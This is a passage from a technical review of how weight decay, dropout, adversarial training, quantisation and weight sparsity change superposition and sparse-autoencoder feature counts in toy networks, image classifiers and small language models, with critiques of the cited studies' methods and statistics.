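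The effect of width is also hard to separate from that of depth. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) proposes that the loss has one part proportional to $1/N$ and another inversely proportional to the number of layers. If a family's depth grows in proportion to its width, as in the Farseer models, no fit can separate the two parts. Liu and Gore consider the Pythia evidence on width less conclusive than the evidence on training time, but report better support from the Chinchilla models, which cover a wider range of shapes.

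The language models reached this state without any rule that lengthens their vectors. Liu and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy may explain this. In the toy model, a feature with no vector adds no loss on inputs where it is absent, because the output is correctly zero. In a language model, a token with no vector gets a score of zero, which may not be low enough to make the token improbable. Giving even a rare token a vector that points away from most contexts therefore reduces the loss. If this is right, weight decay may be much less able to remove tokens from a language model's output matrix than features from the toy model.

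*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) varied the weight decay of language models. Stronger decay steadily lowered the average cosine similarity between output vectors, and its effect on the loss depended on model size. An average over all pairs mostly reflects whether the vectors share one common direction. It can fall even if the vectors of related words move closer together, so the drop does not establish that entanglement decreased.

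### When features occur together

In the sweep by Liu and colleagues, features occur independently, so any overlap between them does harm. Overlap can help when features tend to occur together.

Suppose "December" and "Christmas" are two features with values 0 or 1, in a layer with room for both. The network can give them perpendicular vectors of length 1. It then reads both back perfectly, and the squared weights add up to 2. It can also put both vectors along the same direction, each with length $1/\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the sum of squared weights to 1. When both features are present, each contributes half of its own readout and half of the other's, so both still read as 1.

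When only one of the two words appears, the second arrangement reads both as 1/2, which gives a squared error of 1/2. If this happens with probability $q$, the expected loss is $\lambda + q/2$ when the words share a direction and $2\lambda$ when they are kept apart, so sharing gives the lower loss whenever $q$ is less than $2\lambda$. Without weight decay, keeping them apart is better for any $q$ above zero. Weight decay can therefore change the cosine between two features from 0 to 1, even when the layer has a spare dimension.

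*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) makes the general version of this argument. If a network gives each of $M$ features a vector of about length 1 and relies on the ReLU to remove interference, its squared weights add up to about $M$. If the data vary mostly along $N$ shared directions, the network can store those directions instead, and the total is only $N$. For 10,000 features in 800 dimensions, the totals are 10,000 and 800, so weight decay favours storing the shared directions.

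To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues built a bag-of-words dataset from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common ones such as prepositions. Each sample records which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, ignoring their order and how often they occur. They trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder as in the toy model on about 1.6 million samples. The true features are known because each one is a word.

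The network reconstructs some words almost entirely from other words in the input. When "Beatles" is the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructs it. On real text, the network explains more than half of the variance in whether the word appears, and in 81% of the samples containing it, the other words improve its reconstruction. If the related words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU help prevent a false positive. The months also overlap each other, yet a linear decoder explains 98% of their variance.

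Prieto and colleagues compared networks of several widths trained without weight decay and with a decay strength of 4. They plotted the word vectors with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map while trying to keep neighbours together. Without decay, a network with 200 dimensions grouped words by meaning, with separate clusters for sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions. With decay, they were clear at 800 dimensions and visible over a wider range of widths.

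This fits the theory, but a map is weak evidence about how much weight decay increases overlap. A better test would compare the average cosine similarity within and between categories at each decay strength, using several random seeds. Prieto and colleagues count how many words a decoder can recover in one network with 800 dimensions. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. A count for one network cannot show whether weight decay moves words from the nonlinear group to the linear one.

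Words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance still formed meaningful clusters, so clusters also do not show that a network represents the words in them well. A rare medical term can cluster with other medical terms because the network has learned when medical words appear, even if its activations do not indicate whether this particular term is present.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that stronger weight decay reduced the number of independent directions in the weight matrices, until the weights collapsed altogether. It suggests that language models may need to memorise rare words individually, which could rule out such compact solutions. A rare word that doesn't regularly appear with particular other words has nothing to share a direction with, so weight decay is more likely to remove its representation.

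### Fewer features or shared directions?

The measures designed for independent features can count features as lost when they share a direction. Suppose five features always occur together with equal values. The network can reconstruct all five perfectly by placing them along one direction with vectors of length $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. Since this is below 1/2, $\phi_{1/2}$ counts none of them as represented. The weight-based count that Bereska and colleagues used as a baseline adds up the squared lengths, so it counts only one feature.

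An SAE-based count should fall when decay drops features, but by less than $\phi_{1/2}$. This is an inference, since neither study trained an SAE. Take 1,000 independent features in 100 dimensions with $\alpha = 1$, and suppose that an SAE finds every stored direction with activations in the right proportions. If the host stores all 1,000 features, $F$ is about 180. If decay leaves only the 100 most common, $F$ is about 40. So $\phi_{1/2}$ falls tenfold and $F$ falls by a factor of 4.5, because the lost features had small shares of the activation. The superposition ratio $\psi$ falls from 1.8 to 0.4, although the layer really goes from ten features per dimension to one. The overlap between latents should fall to nearly zero. (All this assumes that the researcher rescales the activations first, since decay may shrink them as well.)

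With correlated features, the SAE could give a similar reading for a different reason. If decay puts "December" and "Christmas" along a single direction, an SAE can find only that direction. It would have one latent where it might previously have had two, so $F$ would fall. The two features would overlap completely, but the dictionary would not show this overlap because both features would share one latent.

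If decay only moves the two vectors closer together, the SAE might keep two latents with a high cosine or, particularly if its L0 is too low, merge them into one. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed 50 known features into 40 dimensions, the overlap between latents was still roughly lowest at the correct L0, so their method of choosing L0 may help here. A researcher would have to apply it to each host separately.

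| Measure | Decay drops independent features | Decay makes correlated features share directions |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi_{1/2}$ | Falls | Falls if the shared vectors become short enough |
| Average cosine between the true features | Falls | Rises |
| Reconstruction of an affected feature | Fails | Works in its usual context |
| $F$ from an SAE (inferred) | Falls | Falls if latents merge |
| Overlap between SAE latents (inferred) | Falls | Rises, or disappears if latents merge |

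A single entanglement score could therefore improve whether the network has lost rare features or tied related features together. Testing a feature with and without its usual companions, as Prieto and colleagues did with "Beatles", can distinguish these cases. In a network whose features are unknown, a researcher could train a classifier on the layer to detect a rare word, then test it on ordinary passages and on passages where the word is out of place. If the classifier fails on both, the layer has probably dropped the word. If it fails only when the word is out of place, the layer's signal for the word probably comes from the surrounding words.

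## What do dropout and adversarial training do to the feature count?

During training, dropout disturbs a network's neurons and adversarial training disturbs its inputs. In a small network that learns parity tasks, dropout lowers the effective feature count $F$. In image classifiers, adversarial training tends to lower $F$ when the task is hard or the network is narrow, and to raise it otherwise. These experiments used only toy models and small classifiers, not language models, and some of the drops in $F$ may have occurred because the networks learned less.

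### Why dropout favours spreading features out

If dropout switches off each neuron with probability one half at every training step, a feature stored on a single neuron disappears half the time. A feature with copies on four neurons disappears only when all four are off, which happens one time in 16.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, turn this into an argument about capacity. They treat each layer as a noisy channel that can carry an amount of information $C$ when nothing interferes. If dropout erases a share $q$ of the neurons in each of $L$ layers, a code with no redundancy loses a share $q$ of what is left every time. A redundant code lets each layer reconstruct what the previous dropout erased before passing it on, so the losses do not compound. The amounts that get through are roughly

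$$C(1-q)^L \;\text{ without redundancy}, \qquad C(1-q) \;\text{ with it}$$

Applying 20% dropout in five layers leaves 33% of the original capacity without redundancy and 80% with it. With the redundant code, however, no layer can use its full capacity $C$.

Marshall and Kirchner conclude that dropout discourages a network from representing each feature with a single neuron. A network can use several neurons for each feature without making any of them polysemantic. For example, if two neurons represent feature A and two others represent feature B, both features survive the loss of any one neuron, and each neuron still responds to only one feature.

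Mixing features provides the same redundancy with fewer neurons. Let A and B each be 1 when present and 0 when absent, and take three neurons with the values A, B and A + 2B. If any one of them drops out, the other two still show which features are present. For instance, if only B is present and the second neuron drops out, the third still has the value 2, whereas it would be 1 if only A were present. So dropout creates a need for redundancy, and a shortage of neurons favours mixing as the way to provide it.

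In the same example, neurons become more polysemantic while the layer represents fewer features. Without dropout, the three neurons could represent three features, one each. With dropout, they represent two, and one neuron responds to both. If the features are equally common and an SAE finds their directions, $F$ falls from 3 to just under 2, and the superposition ratio $\psi$ falls from 1 to about 0.65. Entanglement rises because the two directions, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2), have a cosine of 0.63. Redundancy does not increase $F$, because an SAE needs only one direction for a feature, even if that direction involves many neurons.

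Marshall and Kirchner tested part of this on image autoencoders built from ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. They measured how steeply the variance of a layer's activations declines from the largest principal axis to the smaller ones. Higher dropout generally made the decline steeper, as expected if many neurons carry overlapping information. This supports the claim about redundancy but not the one about polysemanticity, because rotating a layer's axes changes which neurons are mixed without changing these variances.

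### The sparse parity experiment

Bereska and colleagues also measured the effect of dropout on $F$ in the sparse parity network, with one task for each of its three groups of four bits. They gave the host one hidden layer of 16, 32, 64 or 128 neurons and varied the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They used five random seeds and trained three SAEs for each configuration.

$F$ fell steadily as the dropout rate rose, by up to half. The fall was sharp in narrow networks and milder in wide ones.

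Bereska and colleagues attribute the lower feature count under dropout to redundancy. If every feature takes several neurons, fewer features fit, and the network loses the least useful ones. They point out that one might have expected dropout to raise the count, given the argument that it spreads features over more neurons. Their explanation is what the capacity account of Scherlis and colleagues would suggest.

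The effect of width fits this explanation. A hand-built network can solve all three tasks with 12 ReLU neurons, four per task. (If the active group contains $s$ ones, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-3)$ is 1 when $s$ is odd and 0 when it is even.) A layer of 16 neurons has four more than this solution needs, while a layer of 128 could hold ten copies of every neuron.

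### Redundant features or unlearned ones?

However, accuracy fell along with $F$, so the networks with heavy dropout may instead have failed to learn some of the features. A network that has learned two of the three tasks and guesses on the third still gets 83% of answers right. It may have no features for the third task, in which case $F$ would be about a third lower even without any redundancy.

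This explanation also predicts that dropout reduces the feature count most in narrow networks. At a dropout rate of 0.9, a layer of 16 neurons keeps 1.6 of them on average, and on 19% of training examples it keeps none. A layer of 128 keeps about 13. So we cannot use the effect of width to determine whether the missing features were replaced by redundant copies of others or were never there.

Bereska and colleagues propose the redundancy explanation but do not measure redundancy. It can be measured by switching off neurons in the trained network until its answer changes. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) does this with language models specialised in medicine, starting from Marshall and Kirchner's argument. It uses the fraction of neurons a model can lose as a sign of whether a question lies within the model's specialism. The paper does not compare models trained with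 different amounts of dropout, but the same test would work on the parity networks. If hosts trained with dropout can lose more neurons before their answers change than equally accurate hosts trained without it, and have a lower $F$ after their activations are rescaled, the redundancy explanation becomes much more convincing.

### Why adversarial training should reduce superposition

Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. When features overlap, an attacker who wants to change the reading of one feature can also perturb all the others.

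For example, suppose a feature has a direction of length 1 and an inner product of 0.1 with each of 100 others. Changing only that feature's own input by one unit moves its reading by one unit. If the attacker spreads a change of the same total length over all 101 inputs in the best proportions, the reading moves by $\sqrt{1 + 100 \times 0.1^2} \approx 1.41$. If the limit applies to each input separately, as it often does for the pixels of an image, the reading can move by $1 + 100 \times 0.1 = 11$ times the limit. These figures ignore the ReLU, which blocks some attacks. The square of the 1.41 is 2, the reciprocal of the feature's capacity of 1/2, so the less of a dimension a feature has to itself, the easier it is to attack.

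A network trained to resist attacks should therefore reduce the overlap between its features, and storing fewer of them is an obvious way to do so.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, support the first half of this argument. They trained small classifiers on artificial data with fewer dimensions than classes. An automated search for attacks found nearly the same input changes as they calculated from the overlaps between features, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. But they conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. If networks are vulnerable for other reasons too, training against attacks might make them more robust without reducing superposition.

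### Toy models that drop features

Adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with 100 features and 20 dimensions, using an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. Each attack changed the input by 10% of its length. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained models had fewer features per dimension, as measured from the weights by $\|W\|_F^2/N$.

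That number also falls if the network keeps every feature but shortens all the vectors. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, therefore counted the features whose vectors had almost no length. Adversarial training left more of these at all four sparsity levels tested. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Elimadi chose the range of sparsity in which the adversarially trained model consistently drops more features.

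In a second experiment, Elimadi gave the features different strengths, multiplying 30 of the 100 by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity, whereas the model trained only on clean inputs dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi interprets the weak features as "non-robust", a term for patterns that are useful on clean data but that a small attack can overturn.

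The feature strengths make this result almost inevitable. The size of the attack was 10% of the average length of the input, and the strong features account for nearly all of that length, so at the highest sparsity the attack is about five times as large as the value of a weak feature. A network can hardly learn to reproduce a weak feature that the attack can overwhelm in half of the training data. The experiment shows that adversarial training can remove a feature that the layer has room for, but a real network may have few features this weak.

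### Image classifiers that gain them

Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction on image classifiers. Their hosts were fully connected networks (MLPs), small convolutional networks (CNNs) and versions of ResNet-18. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They varied the task's difficulty by training hosts to distinguish 2, 3, 5 or 10 classes. They varied capacity by changing the hosts' width, from 8 to 512 neurons in single-layer MLPs and from 8 to 64 filters in single-layer CNNs.

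They generated attacks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the direction that increases the loss while keeping the total change to the input within a limit $\epsilon$. They used limits of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, where 0 means ordinary training. For every layer, they trained an SAE with four times as many latents as the layer has neurons or channels, and compared $F$ with its value at $\epsilon = 0$.

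| Host network | Change in $F$ under adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Rises, up to twice the baseline |
| Three classes | Rises under weak attacks, then falls under strong ones |
| Ten classes | Falls by up to 60%, especially in early layers |
| Single layer, 8 neurons or filters | Falls, whatever the number of classes |
| Single layer, 512 neurons or 64 filters | Rises, even with ten classes |
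| ResNet-18, early layers | Falls by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18, late layers | Rises, up to four times the baseline |

So adversarial training does not always reduce $F$. Bereska and colleagues fitted a straight line to $F$ against $\epsilon$ for each host and divided its slope by the baseline count. A normalised slope of 1 means that $F$ rises by 10% of the baseline for every 0.1 added to $\epsilon$.

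They then tested how this slope depends on the task and the width. The slope fell by 0.745 at each step from 2 to 3 to 5 to 10 classes. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, this is a difference of about 22% of the baseline count per step, or 67% between the two-class and ten-class tasks. In the single-layer networks, the slope rose by 0.220 for each unit of log width. If the logarithm is natural, the difference between 8 and 512 neurons is about 27% of the baseline at $\epsilon = 0.3$. Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two greyscale datasets, gave lower slopes than MNIST, but the difference was only just significant ($p = 0.047$).

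### Abundance and scarcity

Bereska and colleagues explain these results with two regimes. When the task is easy for the size of the network (abundance), the network has spare capacity and adds features that help it resist attacks. When the task is hard for its size (scarcity), the network has no room for these and has to give up features, as originally predicted.

This is a sensible description of the broad pattern, but the experiments don't identify the extra features or show that they help against attacks. The explanation also depends on the ratio of the task's demands to the network's capacity, and neither quantity has a unit, so a researcher can't calculate in advance the width at which a given network will switch from losing features to gaining them.

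Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that several results do not fit. Two-class MLPs sometimes had fewer features than three-class ones. In some hosts, $F$ rose at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and fell below the baseline at 0.3, a kind of reversal that a straight-line fit cannot show. The first layer lost the most features in MLPs, but the second layer lost the most in CNNs, and the reason is unknown. The evidence was also weaker for MLPs ($p$ of about 0.09) than for CNNs ($p$ below 0.02).

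The scarcity results have the same weakness as the dropout experiment. An MLP with eight hidden neurons may fail to distinguish ten classes under strong attack, and a network that recognises only a few classes needs fewer features. Bereska and colleagues did not match the host networks for accuracy, so some of the decline in $F$ could be due to a failure to learn.

The increases could come partly from the inputs, because Bereska and colleagues measured $F$ on both clean and attacked inputs and pooled the two before fitting each line. Attacks can activate additional latents even in an unchanged host. When Gorton and Lewis attacked a ResNet-18 with PGD, the average number of active latents in its last stage rose from 126 to 351 per image. Pooling also treats two measurements of the same network as independent, which probably makes the standard errors too small. Separate slopes for clean inputs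 would be a fairer test of what training did to the host.

### Four widths of ResNet-18

The largest effect was in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The slope rose by 31 for each unit of the natural logarithm of width, so it was about 65 higher in the widest version than in one an eighth as wide. Adversarial training barely changed the count at the narrowest width, but the slope was close to 80 at the widest.

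This result is based on only four widths (a quarter, a half, one and two times the standard width), so a straight-line fit leaves two degrees of freedom. The reported statistics are also inconsistent. The $t$ value of 15.7 corresponds to $p = 0.004$, but an ordinary regression with the reported $R^2$ of 0.929 would have a $t$ value of about 5.1 and $p$ of about 0.04. The way Bereska and colleagues weighted the points may explain the difference. The direction of the effect is probably right for this network and dataset, but its size is very uncertain.

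The slopes can't be compared with those for the smaller networks either. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, a slope of 80 would mean 25 times the baseline count, far more than the fourfold increase they describe in the late layers. The attacks on CIFAR-10 must have been much weaker than those on the greyscale images, so a moderate rise in $F$ over a tiny range of $\epsilon$ gave a steep slope.

The result also depends on how the layers are averaged. Bereska and colleagues weight each layer by its number of parameters, and the last stage of a standard ResNet-18 contains about three quarters of them. A host that loses half the features in its early layers but gains many in its last stage can therefore count as gaining features overall. In the early layers, adversarial training reduced the feature count, as originally predicted.

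### The same architecture on a harder task

Gorton and Lewis reach the opposite conclusion about ResNet-18. They trained TopK SAEs on one standard version of the network and three versions trained against increasingly large attacks. Other researchers had trained all four on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations first, so differences in scale should not have affected the comparison. Whether the SAEs had 8, 16 or 32 active latents, they reconstructed activations from the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they cannot think of another change that would lower the error.

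Having fewer features active at once would lower the SAE's reconstruction error, even with no change in superposition. Suppose two host models each have equally strong features at right angles, so neither has any superposition. If one uses 16 features at a time and the other uses 10, an SAE limited to eight active latents misses about half of the variance in the first and a fifth in the second. Adversarial training might have reduced the number of features active at once, with or without changing how many the layer stores.

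Even if Gorton and Lewis are right about superposition, their result need not contradict the CIFAR-10 result. Distinguishing 1,000 classes demands much more of a ResNet-18 than distinguishing ten, so the ImageNet hosts could be in the scarcity regime and the CIFAR-10 hosts in the abundance regime. The toy model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, would also be in the scarcity regime. Measuring $F$ in the ImageNet hosts and in versions trained on fewer classes would test this explanation.

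It is harder to tell which regime a language model belongs to, because it has far more capacity than any of these classifiers but also has to predict the next token from tens of thousands of possibilities. The two-regime account gives no way to tell whether the capacity or the number of possible tokens matters more.

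## What has been measured in language models?

Two searches of arXiv found no study that pretrains otherwise identical language models with different weight decay or dropout and compares their features with SAEs, but so limited a search could easily have missed one. A study covered earlier varied the weight decay of language models but measured only the vectors in their output matrices. Liu and colleagues also examined output vectors, but did not vary the weight decay.

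The closest thing to a test of regularisation in a language model comes from transformers trained with most weights forced to zero. At a similar loss, they perform simple tasks with much smaller circuits than ordinary transformers do, but this does not establish that their features overlap less. Most other work measures a single model or changes a model after pretraining, but it still shows several ways a comparison between regularised models could go wrong.

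### How many features does Pythia-70M have?

Bereska and colleagues calculated the effective feature count $F$ throughout Pythia-70M, using SAEs trained by other researchers. Each of the model's six layers has an attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, a running sum that carries information from layer to layer. Every SAE had 32,768 latents for 512 activation dimensions. The inputs were 20,000 texts, each cut to 512 characters, from a large public dataset called the Pile.

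MLP outputs had the highest counts and attention outputs the lowest, with the residual stream in between. The count rose to a peak at MLP 1 (the second of six, counting from zero), fell in the middle layers, rose again and then fell at the end. Bereska and colleagues compare this to earlier findings that intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe a layer's activations, rises and then falls with depth. The early peak fits that pattern, but the second rise does not.

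They give two different counts for the peak. In the text, about 21,000 latents are active for MLP 1 and the entropy-based count is 5,600. In a figure caption, the peak is 10,000 features, or "20×" the number of neurons. The MLP writes its output in 512 dimensions but has 2,048 neurons inside, so there are two candidates for $N$:

| Count for MLP 1 | Per output dimension ($N = 512$) | Per inner neuron ($N = 2{,}048$) |
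|---|---|---|
| 21,000 active latents | 41 | 10 |
| 10,000 features (caption) | 19.5 | 4.9 |
| 5,600 effective features (text) | 10.9 | 2.7 |

A ratio of 20 fits only the count of 10,000 features in 512 dimensions, and those dimensions are not neurons in the usual sense. The safer figure for $F$ is 5,600, which Bereska and colleagues explicitly identify as the entropy-based count and which gives a superposition ratio $\psi$ of about 11. The 10,000 may come from another run or another way of counting, but they do not explain the difference.

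They also report that the count levels off after about 20,000 samples. That is their whole sample, so it is hard to tell whether the count would have risen slowly with more text. Any further growth would probably be small, since the latents that appear last are rare and add little to $F$.

Even if feature splitting inflates the measured $\psi$ of 11, the true value is above 1 unless the SAE uses an average of at least 11 latents per feature. Splitting that heavy is possible because the dictionary has 64 latents per dimension, and there is no count for an untrained Pythia to compare with. Comparisons between components are even less reliable, because the low attention counts could partly reflect smaller activations under the same L1 penalty.

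### Do a few directions really describe an activation?

Every count of this kind assumes that an activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tested this assumption when researchers were just beginning to apply SAEs to language models. They used sparse coding, which minimises the same loss as an L1-trained SAE but optimises the coefficients $\alpha$ separately for each activation instead of using an encoder.

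Their preferred score divides the loss by the penalty $\lambda$ times the largest coefficient, with each quantity averaged over activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\alpha\|_1}{\lambda \max_i \alpha_i}$$

When the reconstruction is perfect, the score is the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest one. Four features with coefficients of 1 give a score of 4, while coefficients of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give a score of 2. So the score counts active features, with weak ones counting for less. On artificial data, it matched the true number of active features for scores below about 20, then flattened out.

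The input embeddings of several small language models, including GPT-2 and versions of BERT, scored much lower than Gaussian noise. The score grew with the size of the embedding, but more slowly. In four BERT models, the number of active features was lowest in the embedding layer, rose with depth and fell again in the last layers. This need not conflict with the early peak in Pythia-70M, because the score counts the features active at once, whereas $F$ describes how activation spreads over the whole dictionary.

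Deng and colleagues treat the low scores as evidence for sparse features, but the Gaussian noise is a rather weak control because it varies equally in every direction, which real embeddings generally do not. If the embeddings varied in only ten of 512 dimensions, ten directions would describe them all, even if every feature were always active. Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the embeddings would be a fairer comparison. Comparing against an untrained network would also help, because Heap and colleagues found that SAEs reconstruct untrained and trained networks about equally well.

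Deng and colleagues designed the score to be unaffected by activation size, but the fit used to compute it still depends on $\lambda$, so anyone using the score to compare regularised hosts has to rescale the activations first.

### A transformer that gains nothing from a larger dictionary

*Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) offers a way to test for superposition without relying on a count. Yıldırım trained PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts quantities such as electricity use and road traffic from short stretches of past values. The model had a single layer with between 32 and 256 MLP neurons, and its forecasts were broadly comparable to published results from a three-layer version. Yıldırım then trained SAEs with half as many latents as neurons, the same number, and four times as many.

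For each SAE, he replaced the MLP's activations with the reconstruction and measured how much worse the forecasts became. If the layer held many more features than neurons, the largest dictionary should recover many features that the smallest one misses. Across eight benchmarks, the average difference between the two was only 0.214%. Multiplying the ten most active latents by five also changed the forecasts by an average of only 0.031, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

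The extra latents in the larger SAEs reduced the reconstruction error but made no difference to the forecasts. This is better evidence than the number of active latents, which could have given the opposite impression. On the benchmark ETTh1, the layer has 32 neurons and the largest SAE has 128 latents, about 122 of which fire at some point, or nearly four per neuron. Yet the reconstructions from 16 and from 128 latents each changed the forecasting error by less than 0.3%. Yıldırım's abstract describes large parts of the bigger dictionaries as inactive, but this is true only for the traffic data, where 55 to 66% of latents never fired at three of the four forecast lengths. On the other benchmarks, at most 7% were dead.

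Forecasting error is a coarse test, and a layer could hold features that these benchmarks barely use. Yıldırım claims only that good forecasts do not require superposition, which he attributes to the simplicity of the task. But he trained every network with 20% dropout and no weight decay, and dropout lowered $F$ in the sparse parity networks. He trained no networks without dropout for comparison, so his experiment can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of dropout.

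The same test would suit language models. A researcher could replace one layer's activations with reconstructions from dictionaries of increasing size and plot each regularised model's loss against dictionary size. If dropout had removed features that the model uses, the loss should level off at a smaller dictionary. Latents with no effect on the output would no longer inflate the result, but splitting still could, since a larger dictionary can improve a reconstruction by splitting features more finely.

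### Changes that the loss does not reveal

Comparing regularised models that have the same loss is a sensible precaution, but models with nearly the same loss can still differ in their features. Duan (2026) found this in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* by changing a model after training.

Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values and a 4-bit weight only 16. Duan rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to the nearest available value, then ran the original and rounded models on the same text. The SAE stayed fixed, so any change in a latent's activations came from rounding the model's weights. Duan counted a latent as surviving if its activations before and after rounding correlated above 0.9, and as damaged if they correlated below 0.5. Duan excluded latents that fired on no more than 0.1% of tokens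 in the original model.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better:

| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Pythia-70M: latents surviving | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: latents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
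| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 6 bits, nearly half of Gemma's latents no longer matched their original activations, while perplexity rose by only 4%. None of these latents scored below 0.5 on this comparison, so rounding had degraded them without destroying them. Perplexity appeared to improve at 7 bits, which is odd because it got worse at 8 bits. The evaluation may partly explain this, since it split the text into blocks of 256 tokens and gave the model no earlier context. However, perplexity also improved at 6 bits in a second evaluation with longer contexts. In Pythia-70M, perplexity was a clearer sign that the latents had changed.

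Weak latents were the least likely to survive. Duan divided Gemma's latents into quarters by their highest activation, and at 6 bits, 92% of the strongest quarter survived but only 5% of the weakest. Noise alone would produce this pattern. If rounding adds independent noise with half the standard deviation of a latent's activations, the correlation falls to $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.89$, just below the cutoff. The same amount of noise would barely affect a latent ten times as strong.

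Pruning small weights had a similar effect to rounding. When Duan set the smallest 17.5% of the targeted weights in Pythia-70M to zero, perplexity rose by 13.5% and 61.0% of latents survived, much as with rounding to 6 bits. The damage to each latent from pruning had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the damage from rounding. This supports the noise explanation, because it suggests that a latent's vulnerability depends more on how weak it is than on how the weights changed.

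None of this measures entanglement. If a change to the host model rotated all its feature directions together, a fixed SAE would show heavy damage even though the angles between features had not changed. For the same reason, an SAE trained on one model is poorly suited to measuring another that started from different random weights. Rounding also happens after training, so the model's features cannot adjust to it as they would to a regulariser during training.

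Individual neurons can also become more or less polysemantic without any change in the loss. *DUNE* (2026) introduces a method that rewrites a trained network's polysemantic neurons to respond more selectively while preserving its next-token predictions. This result and the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, which had the same loss but very different neurons, suggest that the loss is a poor guide to polysemanticity.

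### Training with most weights at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains language models with all but a small share of their weights held at zero. It enforces this sparsity directly rather than through an L1 penalty.

Such a constraint should affect how features line up with neurons. A neuron needs 100 nonzero weights to read all of a feature spread over 100 dimensions of the residual stream, but only one if the feature lies along a single dimension. A model limited to few nonzero weights should therefore tend to learn features that line up with its axes.

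The experiment compared a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining loss on a set of simple tasks. For each task, the researchers pruned each model to find the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do the task. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing only the circuit severely impaired performance, so the rest of the network could not easily do the task without it. Making the weights sparser also made the residual stream's activations sparser.

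If circuit size counts connections, some of the 16-fold reduction may come simply from the network having fewer of them. Ten neurons that feed ten others have 100 possible connections in a dense network, but only 20 if each receiving neuron may keep just two inputs, even if every neuron responds to exactly the same things as before. Sparser activations would not rule out polysemanticity either, since the neurons in Bricken and colleagues' sparsest networks were still polysemantic.

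The comparison at similar loss also does not account for the larger size or longer training that a sparse model may need to reach that loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes these models as retaining "some language modeling capability", which suggests that the sparsity constraint reduces capability.

That study examined single weights instead of circuits. It used a weight-sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on a collection of simple stories, and Pythia-70M as a dense control. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had explanations that passed its two checks, far more than in the dense models. The pair trained on stories is the most useful part of the design because both models learned from the same kind of data. Computing $F$ and the overlap between latents for both would come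 close to the missing experiment, if the researcher also rescaled the activations and ran the other checks needed for comparing hosts.

Another way to constrain superposition is to change the activation function. Bereska and colleagues propose doing this with softmax linear units and measuring the effect on robustness, but they leave it for future work.

### Penalising correlated features

*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) applies a regulariser later, when a trained language model learns from pairs of answers which ones people prefer. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The paper reports that adding a penalty on correlated features made activations more diverse, widened the gap between the model's implicit scores for preferred and rejected answers, and improved alignment performance on three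 datasets. DPO without the penalty also increased monosemanticity, by the paper's own measure.

That measure is a proxy based on how correlated the features are, so a penalty on correlation should improve it almost by construction. Correlation can also be low when features are completely mixed. If two independent features have equal variance, rotating them 45 degrees away from the neuron axes makes both neurons polysemantic. The neurons' covariance is half the difference between the features' variances, so it is zero and the penalty has nothing to correct. The gains in preference tuning may well be real, but they are weak evidence that the penalty separated any features.

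### Following features through pretraining

Several studies fit SAEs to the same language model at different stages of pretraining. They vary the amount of training and keep the regularisation fixed, but here too it is difficult to decide whether two networks have the same features.

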